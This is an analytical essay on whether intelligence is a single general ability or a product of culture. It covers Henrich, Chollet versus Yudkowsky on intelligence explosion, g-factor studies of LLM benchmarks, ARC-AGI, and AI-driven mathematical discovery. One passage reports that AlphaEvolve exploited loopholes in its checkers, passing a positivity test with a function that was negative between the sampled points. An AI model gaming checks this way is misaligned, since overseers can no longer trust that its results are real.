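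The evidence from living and recent hunter-gatherers gives Henrich little support either. Larger groups have not reliably had more complicated tools, and climate and the risk of going hungry seem to matter more. The Tasmanians may have dropped some tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich and several colleagues replied that Vaesen's group had misunderstood the models. A 2010 study by Michelle Kline and Boyd also found more kinds of fishing tool on Pacific islands with larger populations, so population size may well matter in some places. The figure of 4,550 is not an established fact about Tasmania, because nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ there and another plausible pair of values would give a very different answer.

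It is easier to test whether learners pick good teachers in a laboratory. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues asked 3,450 people to put an unknown sequence of numbers in order. The participants were divided into 20 populations of 12 generations, and each generation passed its solutions on to the next. A few participants discovered sorting methods that computer scientists already knew. These complicated methods survived in populations where people could choose whom to learn from. In the other populations they often died out, and people settled on simpler methods that were easier to pass on but worked less well.

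Henrich wrote a commentary on the result. Bownds (2022), *Humans don't have culture because we're smart*, is a blog post that takes its title from a sentence in the commentary ending "we're smart because we have culture". Henrich argues that people inherit ways of thinking as well as tools through culture. Long division is a good example, because hardly anyone could invent it but most children can learn it. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) calls the opposite view the "myth of the heroic brain".

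The experiment supports him on preservation. But the population could preserve only methods that somebody had discovered, and people rarely discovered good ones. If nobody had had an unusual idea, the group would have had no alternatives to choose between.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet turned the cultural argument against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that most of human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. A clever human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". People with extremely high IQs don't solve all the great problems or take over the world, as they should if brainpower were what mattered. So an AI with a superhuman brain would do little better than a clever person in the same surroundings. Civilisation as a whole may one day produce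 such an AI, but in Chollet's view the AI could no more design its own superior than any of us can. (Two years later he proposed a measure of intelligence based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, which sits more comfortably with the idea that individuals have some.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligent AI, answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asks most often why each argument doesn't also apply to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is also part of a larger system, and its surroundings limit what it can do, but humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees. Someone who had seen only chimpanzees, and knew that even the cleverest never built a rocket, would have been wrong to conclude that no primate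 ever could.

The same reasoning answers Chollet's point about high IQs. Einstein's brain was about the same size as everyone else's and ran at the same speed. Sexual reproduction also keeps complicated machinery much the same across a species. If an adaptation needed ten genes and only half the population carried each one, about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Yudkowsky is right that the range of human talent is therefore narrow, and that we can infer little from it about a mind with a brain a hundred times larger. Chollet observed small differences between people but drew a conclusion about much larger differences between minds.

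Yudkowsky answers the objection about culture with the game of Go, for which accumulated culture proved unnecessary even though it had seemed indispensable. Human players had built up their understanding over many centuries, and even a very talented person who reinvented the game alone would lose to an ordinary professional. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, started with the rules and no human games, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human.

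The example proves that a store of human knowledge is sometimes replaceable, but not how often. A program can practise Go or chess without waiting for experiments, while work on curing malaria has to wait for them. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the general problem of how to reason. He may be right, but a difference of degree could still mean decades of experiments.

Yudkowsky also mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. Kasparov won, with a tiny fraction of his opponents' total brain matter. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine very inefficiently, because speech is such a slow connection between them. That is a fair point about crowds that vote on moves, but it is less convincing about civilisation, which doesn't usually work by voting. Kasparov also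 benefited from culture, since he had grown up in the Soviet Union, which had the best chess teaching in the world, and he later admitted that he had read his opponents' discussions during the game.

Chollet's strongest evidence was that children who grow up without human company never develop ordinary human abilities. Yudkowsky compares this to vision: the visual cortex develops badly in an animal raised in the dark, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Light was reliably present while vision evolved, and parents were reliably present while the human brain evolved, so neither had to be able to develop without them. These cases therefore show that a human brain needs company, but not how much of the resulting intelligence the company supplied.

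An AGI's developers would give it books, the internet and people to talk to, so it would begin with most of what Chollet says matters. His argument implies a limit on such a machine only if it could do no more with these resources than a person can. A person starts from nothing at birth and can read only a few thousand books in a lifetime, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind without those handicaps would go much further. In 2017, neither man could measure how much further.

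### Large models as cultural technology

Other critics accept that large AI models contain human culture but deny that they contain much else. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should stop thinking of these models as intelligent agents and see them as a new cultural and social technology. Such technologies let people use what others have learned, and earlier examples include writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, but nobody believes that the price thinks. A large model similarly condenses an enormous quantity of text into a form that can answer questions.

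This view explains why LLMs know so much more than any one person, why they were bad for so long at things nobody writes down, and why Harnad's puzzle about ungrounded words is less puzzling than it looks. It is also a useful guide to the effects of LLMs, since printing and bureaucracy changed societies a great deal although neither is a person.

The argument is weaker as a case that the models have no intelligence of their own, because something can be both a cultural technology and an agent. People can consult a scholar who has read everything on the Peninsular War to learn what others have found out about it, and the scholar also has a mind. A system that only condensed culture would add nothing to it, and that is hard to say of models that now prove theorems nobody had proved. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that developers got these results by adding search and training by reward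 to a cultural technology. That may be correct, but they would then be conceding that the finished system does more than pass culture on.

Henrich's theory conflicts with this reply. If people are smart because they absorbed algorithms and ideas from their culture, a machine that has absorbed the same ideas can't be disqualified for getting them from people. Gopnik, who studies how children learn, would point to a remaining difference: children also explore the world and find out things that nobody told them. That is a good reason to doubt that text alone is enough, but it is a claim about individual minds rather than groups.

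### Rocks

In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes replies to the cultural objection by noting that billions of humans, over thousands of years, developed language, science and a $100 trillion economy from scratch. He argues that billions of rocks could not have done the same, and neither could billions of today's LLMs. Individual humans must therefore contribute something that rocks and today's LLMs lack, and brain-like AGIs would by definition have it too.

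This is plainly true, but it refutes only the view that cooperation works whatever the cooperators are like, which no serious sceptic holds. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson say that evolution gave people an unusual brain that is good at learning from others. The rocks example shows that individual ability is necessary, but not that it explains the gains.

A house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why the house burned today and not yesterday, because it was there on both days. Similarly, human brains have probably changed little in the past 50,000 years, so the growth of knowledge and population explains far better than intelligence why there are computers now and were none in the Ice Age. But the question of why people have computers and chimpanzees do not can't be answered without reference to brains. Byrnes is answering this second question, while the sceptics' evidence about Inuit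 kayaks and Tasmanian tools mostly concerns the first.

Chimpanzees would therefore have made a better example than rocks. They live in groups, learn from each other and have had as much time as we have. If the cultural theorists are right, chimpanzees mainly lack the ability to copy accurately and build on what they copy. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) suggests that the hunter-gatherer way of life, in mobile camps full of unrelated people, came before the mental abilities that culture requires and caused them to evolve. The order matters little for AI, because people now have these abilities however they arose, and an engineer who reproduced them would get the benefit without recreating that way of life.

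Language is the part of Byrnes's claim that has come closest to a historical test. Before the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived apart from each other, and deaf children had only "homesign", the gestures each child had worked out with a hearing family. In 1977 a school in Managua brought together about 50 deaf children, and within a few years several hundred attended it or a nearby vocational school. Their teachers tried, mostly without success, to teach them to lip-read Spanish. The children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the bus, and began to build a new language, which linguists call Nicaraguan Sign Language.

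In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek reported how Nicaraguan Sign Language had changed. They asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans gestured the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as they appear in the cartoon, and signers from the school's first group of pupils usually did the same. Signers who had joined the school later, as young children, usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Splitting an event into parts that can be reused in other sentences is a basic property of all languages, and here it seems to have come from the children learning the language, not from a teacher.

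The Managua case supports Byrnes on an important point, because the children had no grammatical language to follow and a new one took shape in about a decade, not thousands of years. Pinker had already observed in *The cognitive niche* that people can develop language without a longstanding linguistic community. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that complex abilities always need many generations of cultural accumulation.

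But no child created the language alone. Homesign has some structure, such as a regular order for gestures, but it usually remains much simpler than a full language. The rest appeared only when the children met, and the grammar became richer when a second wave of young children learned from the first. "From scratch" is also slightly too strong, since the children had homesigns to pool and lived among hearing people who gestured. The most accurate version of Byrnes's claim is that a group of human children can create a language with very little to start from, because each child looks for grammar and supplies it where it's missing. Both the group and this ability are necessary, since a single child doesn't create a full language and a group of chimpanzees wouldn't either.

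### A billion AGIs

Byrnes also replies that a group of billions of AGIs who exchange ideas in language "is … also an AGI", and that it would just need billions of times more chips. Yudkowsky similarly tells Chollet that it hardly matters whether one agent or a hundred agents do the work, as long as the whole behaves coherently from outside.

The reply is that groups do matter, as the sceptics argue, but humans aren't the only ones who can form them. It succeeds as an answer to the claim that machines can't match human achievement, because nothing in Henrich's theory requires the learners to be biological. If many minds that teach and copy each other produce technology, many artificial minds should be able to do so too. Developers have already begun to run AI agents in large teams.

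It works less well as a defence of intelligence. By the same definition, the human species is a general intelligence that uses eight billion brains, and a sceptic could accept that, since it locates intelligence in the group, as the sceptic does. The definition also makes it easy to confuse two senses of "an AGI", a single mind and a society of minds. When Byrnes writes "Don't underestimate what one AGI can do!", he means one that may contain billions of minds. A single brain-like AGI on one machine might be no more able to reinvent the kayak than the Polar Inuit were. If he is right that such an AGI needs only one graphics card, a society of a billion would need a billion cards, plus any laboratories and factories it used.

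Henrich's equation shows how a society of machines would differ from a human one. Some skill is lost whenever people teach it, which is why $a$ is large and why small groups struggle. Software can be copied perfectly, so $a$ would be zero, and a society of AGIs could not forget how to build a boat as a human group can when an epidemic kills its elders. But if every copy stays the same, $b$ is also zero, because no copy is better than the others, so there is nothing to select and the average never changes. To improve, the machines would have to become different from each other, by working on different problems or learning from different mistakes, and then share what each had learned. People share what they learn through speech and writing. AGIs might be able to exchange parts of what they have learned directly, though no one knows whether that would work for a brain-like system, in which each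 copy's knowledge may be arranged differently.

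## Whether one ability underlies many different tasks

A society of AGIs could leave algebra to one member and moving furniture to another, but a single mind has to do both. If its skill at algebra is unrelated to its skill at moving furniture, calling it generally intelligent adds little to a list of the things it can do. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people's abilities correlate, and researchers now apply the same statistical methods to AI systems.

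In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every mix of mental tests they tried. They measure it with correlations, where 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on another, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

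Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that each score has two parts:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + s_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, $g$ is a general factor that affects every test, and $s_i$ is everything that affects only that test. The loading, $\lambda_i$, is how strongly the test depends on $g$. When scores are standardised, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If every loading is 0.7, every correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and $g$ accounts for 49 per cent of the variance (the differences between people's scores). In real data, $g$ usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

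Few psychologists dispute that scores on different mental tests are correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the g factor, a statistic that summarises test scores, from the claim that one mental capacity causes them. In his comparison with horsepower, Pinker accepts the statistic but rejects the causal claim.

The g factor also measures only how people differ. A thousand identical copies of Einstein would differ in their test scores only by chance, so a statistician would find no g factor among them, however brilliant they were. Byrnes's theory is mainly about what human brains have in common, which this statistic can't measure.

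### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to produce imaginary test scores that seemed to have a general factor behind them, although he had put none in. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small abilities, and being good at one has no connection with being good at any other. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the total for those 500. Any two tests share about 250 abilities, because half of the 500 in one test will, on average, also be in the other. About half of what determines one score therefore also determines the other, and the tests correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5.

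More generally, if there are $N$ abilities and test $i$ draws on a share $p_i$ of them, the expected correlation between two tests is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{N p_i p_j}{\sqrt{N p_i}\,\sqrt{N p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}$$

This has the same form as Spearman's rule, with $\sqrt{p_i}$ as the loading. When every test draws on half the abilities, each loading is about 0.71 and the "general factor" accounts for half the variance. A psychologist with only the scores couldn't tell whether they came from Thomson's imaginary people or Spearman's.

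In Thomson's model, $g$ would still be useful, because someone with a high $g$ has many small abilities and will probably do well on a new test. But neuroscientists would find no single source of $g$ in the brain, and engineers would have to build many abilities instead of one. The model's weak point is its assumption that a vocabulary test uses half of the mind's small abilities. If each test used only a tenth, the correlations between tests would fall to 0.1, far below the real ones.

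The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out unrelated and then help each other to grow. A child who knows many words learns more from a science lesson, and the lesson teaches the child new words. With only two abilities, each stops growing when

$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2 \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

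$K_1$ and $K_2$ are the levels the abilities would reach alone, and $m$ is how much each helps the other. If $m$ is ¼, a child whose two $K$ values are both 10 ends up with about 13.3 in each ability. A child with 10 and 6 ends up with about 12.3 and 9.1. The stronger ability gains less than it did in the first child because the weaker one helps it less. Among many children whose $K$ values are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at $2m/(1+m^2)$, or about 0.47. Mutualism can therefore produce a correlation close to the human average too, without any general ability.

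### The same pattern in AI systems

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in 591 LLMs, using 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. Both figures are higher than is usual for people. Yet the median model solved only about 9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A group of systems can therefore have a very strong general factor and still be bad at many of the abilities it covers.

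*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that three weighted combinations of benchmark scores captured about 97 per cent of the variance among 77 models. The first was roughly an average of every benchmark. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on the same regularity, using 41 benchmarks to put models on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares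 the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. This makes it hard to plot an intelligence explosion meaningfully, because the shape of the curve depends on the units.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's index predicts its scores on the separate benchmarks well. This is better evidence for a single ability than the existence of the index, since any 41 numbers can be averaged. The analysis also found a weaker pattern in which some models were unusually good at using a computer to carry out tasks and unusually bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme examples were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

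### Ability, scale or shared data

If a psychologist tested toddlers and adults together on vocabulary and tying shoelaces, the scores would correlate strongly because the adults would be better at both. Epoch AI warns that AI models from different years similarly differ on almost any task, which makes benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

Krakauer dealt with this by calculating the score expected for a model's release date, then checking whether models that beat expectations on one test also beat them on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made the same adjustment with newer models and more tests. The table also includes *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), whose factor analysis did not adjust for release date. The methods differ slightly, so the important comparison is between the last two columns.

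| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained by the leading factor | Share after adjusting for release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |

A large general factor remains in both cases, so the passage of time explains only part of it. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes some real progress, since later models are often more capable.

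Krakauer nevertheless thinks that AI is becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, but the second figure comes from only four models. Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks and found that the remainders correlated at −0.24 on average, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But the factor was very nearly a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders add up to about zero and must correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like. The correlations between particular remainders are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with postgraduate science questions, and school arithmetic with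 writing short programs.

Zhu asked whether benchmarks based on paid professional work measure something different from academic tests, and found that they didn't form a separate factor. But three factors predicted each benchmark from the others slightly better than one did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. A single number therefore leaves out a small amount of real information.

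Larger models usually have higher general scores. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Scale explains little by itself, though people sometimes offer it as an alternative to ability. A bigger network might have more of one general ability or more of Thomson's small abilities, and the scores would look alike in both cases.

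Shared training data is a more serious alternative explanation. Developers train most LLMs on much the same internet text, and some of that text contains the tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, lowered six models' scores by 7 percentage points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, so a model that had memorised it would have done well on all nine. Still, a 7-point drop suggests that memory of the exact wording accounts for only a modest part of the scores.

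Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent world, the abilities really are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI counts the pattern in Claude's scores as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

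### Proofs and coffee mugs

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, contrast "familiar intelligence", which resembles ours, with the "strange intelligence" of machines that are far better than people at some things and worse at others. They expect AI to stay strange because its design is so unlike a brain's. Ranking such minds on a single scale requires deciding how much each ability counts, and they argue that for every reasonable set of weights, another equally reasonable set gives a very different ranking.

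Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, unintentionally shows how much an overall score can depend on how it is calculated. An earlier team had scored GPT-5 in ten areas taken from the psychology of human abilities, and the plain average was 58 per cent. Fourati wanted weak areas to count for more, and his method turned the same ten scores into 24 per cent. His method uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories would have made the mean zero. Fourati therefore replaced zeros with a tiny constant and got a geometric mean of 16 per cent. A constant a thousand times larger would still be tiny, but it would roughly double that result.

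If one system is better than another at everything, it ranks higher however you weight the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that general intelligence exists in one sense, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and say that it comes in degrees. They reject a single scale of intelligence, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on one.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of all wrong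 answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

These figures make models look somewhat worse at easy tasks than they are, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. People would also score lower if they had to be right every time. But the errors are concentrated in vision, which suggests that seeing and reasoning are partly separate in these systems. Someone who believes in general intelligence could reply that a mathematician with cataracts might miscount the mugs too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about optical illusions, which fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to a creature with different eyes. They conclude that neither a bizarre mistake nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

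*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality directly, instead of intelligence, by arranging tasks by difficulty and recording how success falls as they get harder. A system that solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it would count as more general than one whose successes are scattered. A model that can prove theorems but can't count mugs would score badly only if counting mugs is the easier task, which may be true only for creatures with good eyesight. The paper's formula also gives a lower score when successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty, so a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 comes out as less general than one that solves everything only up to difficulty 1. The formula therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of about the same ability.

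### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, whose essay on culture drew Yudkowsky's reply, thinks that most tests measure the wrong thing. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. His own measure rewards efficiency in learning new skills, and without its weights and averages it comes down to a ratio:

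$$\text{intelligence} \sim \frac{\text{difficulty of generalisation}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The top line is large when a learner has to handle situations very unlike any it has met before. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. AlphaZero plays better than any human, but it needed tens of millions of practice games. The full formula averages over a range of tasks, so someone still has to choose the tasks, as with Legg and Hutter's measure.

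Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test his idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing more facts gives little advantage.

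Early LLMs did very badly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on them, using an enormous amount of computing. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. Fourati reports that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent on it, and by the end of that year GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50 per cent.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether such a fast rise came from models becoming better at learning or from developers training them on large numbers of similar puzzles. Such training adds to the experience in the denominator of Chollet's ratio, so gains from it don't count as intelligence by his measure. Dhar and colleagues add that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't reliably do better on LMArena, a site where people choose between chatbots' answers. This suggests that the puzzles are a poor guide to general usefulness, although people may also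 choose an answer because they like its tone.

### Strength and intelligence

Critics sometimes accuse believers in AGI of treating intelligence as a Platonic essence, a perfect thing that exists apart from any particular skill. Scott Alexander replies in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that intelligence only has to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist", as a bundle of useful correlations.

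Alexander compares intelligence to strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is a short way of saying that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at something. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it's unclear whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and one of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. He says people could fairly drop the word "strength" if arm strength, grip strength and winning fights turned out to be unrelated.

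He also uses strength to explain how an intelligence explosion could be coherent. Suppose someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become even stronger, and understanding why doesn't require a Platonic theory of strength.

The comparison with strength is a good defence of the word "intelligence", but it fits Thomson's model at least as well as Spearman's. Strength comes from hundreds of muscles rather than a single organ, and the muscles tend to be strong or weak together because of hormones, health and exercise. If intelligence is like that, it is real but may have no simple core for a small team to discover. As a mechanism, Alexander suggests that a bigger and better-arranged neural network with more training data gets better at a very wide range of things. The comparison with strength can't establish this claim about how brains and machines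 work.

Chen and his three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI already has general intelligence, and their argument doesn't require a common mechanism either. A system could meet their standard of breadth and depth with a thousand unrelated skills, even if it sometimes miscounted mugs. They are right that LLMs are general in the sense of "not specific", since an LLM can discuss contract law and write software, unlike a chess program.

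The case for saying that LLMs match the breadth of a competent adult is weaker. It depends partly on how much the gaps in their abilities matter, and GPT-5 had a large one: it scored zero for storing memories. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he couldn't live on his own because he forgot each conversation soon after it ended. Developers can give an AI notes and other outside memory, which may be enough for many jobs, but a high average across short tests wouldn't show whether it was.

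### What training experiments could settle

More correlations between finished models probably won't show how many abilities there are, because the rival explanations predict similar correlations. But researchers can improve one ability in an AI and see what else changes, which is hard to do with people. The table gives the predictions in their simplest form, assuming that each of Thomson's tests draws on half the abilities and that $m$ is ¼ for mutualism.

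| Explanation | Correlation between two tests | Gain on the second test for each point gained on the first |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability, which training improves | 0.5 | 1 |
| Many small abilities (Thomson) | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Two abilities that help each other (mutualism) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated abilities that developers improve together | Any | 0 |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because training can teach tricks that work on only one test. A second test would then show no gain even if a shared ability existed. But if a model trained only on geometry proofs became much better at planning weddings, that would be strong evidence for a shared ability, provided the training data contained no wedding plans. If mathematics, law and logistics each needed separate training and improvements in one never spread to the others, the contingent explanation would look right.

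Epoch AI suggests a simpler check, which is to give models an unusual test that none of them has been trained on and see whether their scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have been trained on. Epoch AI also notes that developers are spending heavily on specialised training material for particular industries. This might be because abilities don't transfer, or because developers have found that training in one industry helps in others.

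Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim needs a different test. If the gaps in models' abilities closed until one model was better than people at everything people care about, every reasonable weighting of those abilities would rank it above them, and the objection to ranking would lose most of its practical importance. If each new generation of models had equally surprising new gaps, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case would be stronger. Neither outcome would settle whether Byrnes is right about the brain, since he thinks LLMs run the wrong kind of algorithm. If skills fail to transfer in LLMs, that could be one of the ways LLMs differ from people.

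## What discoveries made by AI show about thinking and search

Most benchmark questions have known answers, but since 2025 AI systems have also answered questions that nobody had answered before. These cases bear more directly on whether invention comes from thinking or from trial and error. The evidence from each case depends on how the system produced candidate answers, how they were checked, and how much people contributed.

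### Trial and error by machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works by trial and error. It keeps a collection of programs that all attempt the same problem. An LLM rewrites parts of the better ones, a checking program runs and scores each new version, and the high-scoring versions become the starting point for the next round. This is Campbell's variation and selection, except that the variation isn't blind, because the LLM has learned from an enormous amount of human code.

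Google DeepMind tried its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it 20 per cent of the time. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They usually had it write programs that search for an answer instead of stating one, so a single call to the LLM could set off a search through millions of candidates. Better guesses reduced the number of LLM samples needed, from millions in an earlier system with smaller LLMs to thousands in AlphaEvolve. More calls could make up for a weaker LLM on one fairly easy problem, where a cheap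 LLM needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, more calls weren't enough, and the cheap LLM never found the most elaborate constructions.

AlphaEvolve worked best when the score rose smoothly as a candidate improved. In one problem, the researchers wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touched each other. Scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting how many touched, because a count gives no credit for a near miss. The system also exploited loopholes. For instance, if a checker tested only some points to see whether a function was positive, a candidate could pass even if it was negative between them.

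People therefore did some of the thinking, and they did more when they advised the AI. AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the person using it was an expert in the problem. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a small set of points with a certain property, and its results were much worse than the best known. When they told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it improved immediately and eventually matched that size. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed something similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem sound easier than it was.

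Georgiev and colleagues say setting up a problem took a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true, because a question mathematicians have already stated precisely is much easier to set up than one from a working laboratory.

Similar open-source systems do a lot of tinkering. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common change was to adjust a number in the program. Changes to the program's overall design were less common but more likely than average to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. In 13 of 15 cases, when the researchers took a program from the middle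 of a run and tuned its numbers with a standard method, it did at least as well as the run's final program. These results may not apply to AlphaEvolve, but they give sceptics a good example of a machine that makes progress without keeping track of what it has learned.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It is short enough to print:

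$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The formula turns any three numbers into three others. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space around a point, is −2 everywhere, so it never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The conjecture implied that such a formula could never send two distant points to the same place either. But this one sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand.

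Finding the formula is much harder than checking it, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 quantities have to cancel exactly, but three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a formula.

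That rules out only the blindest kind of trial and error. A search limited to formulas with a helpful symmetry would have far fewer equations to satisfy. The clever step would then be choosing the right symmetry, and it isn't clear whether a person or the model did that. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Fable with work leading to the formula. Those credits don't show how much Alpöge guided the model.

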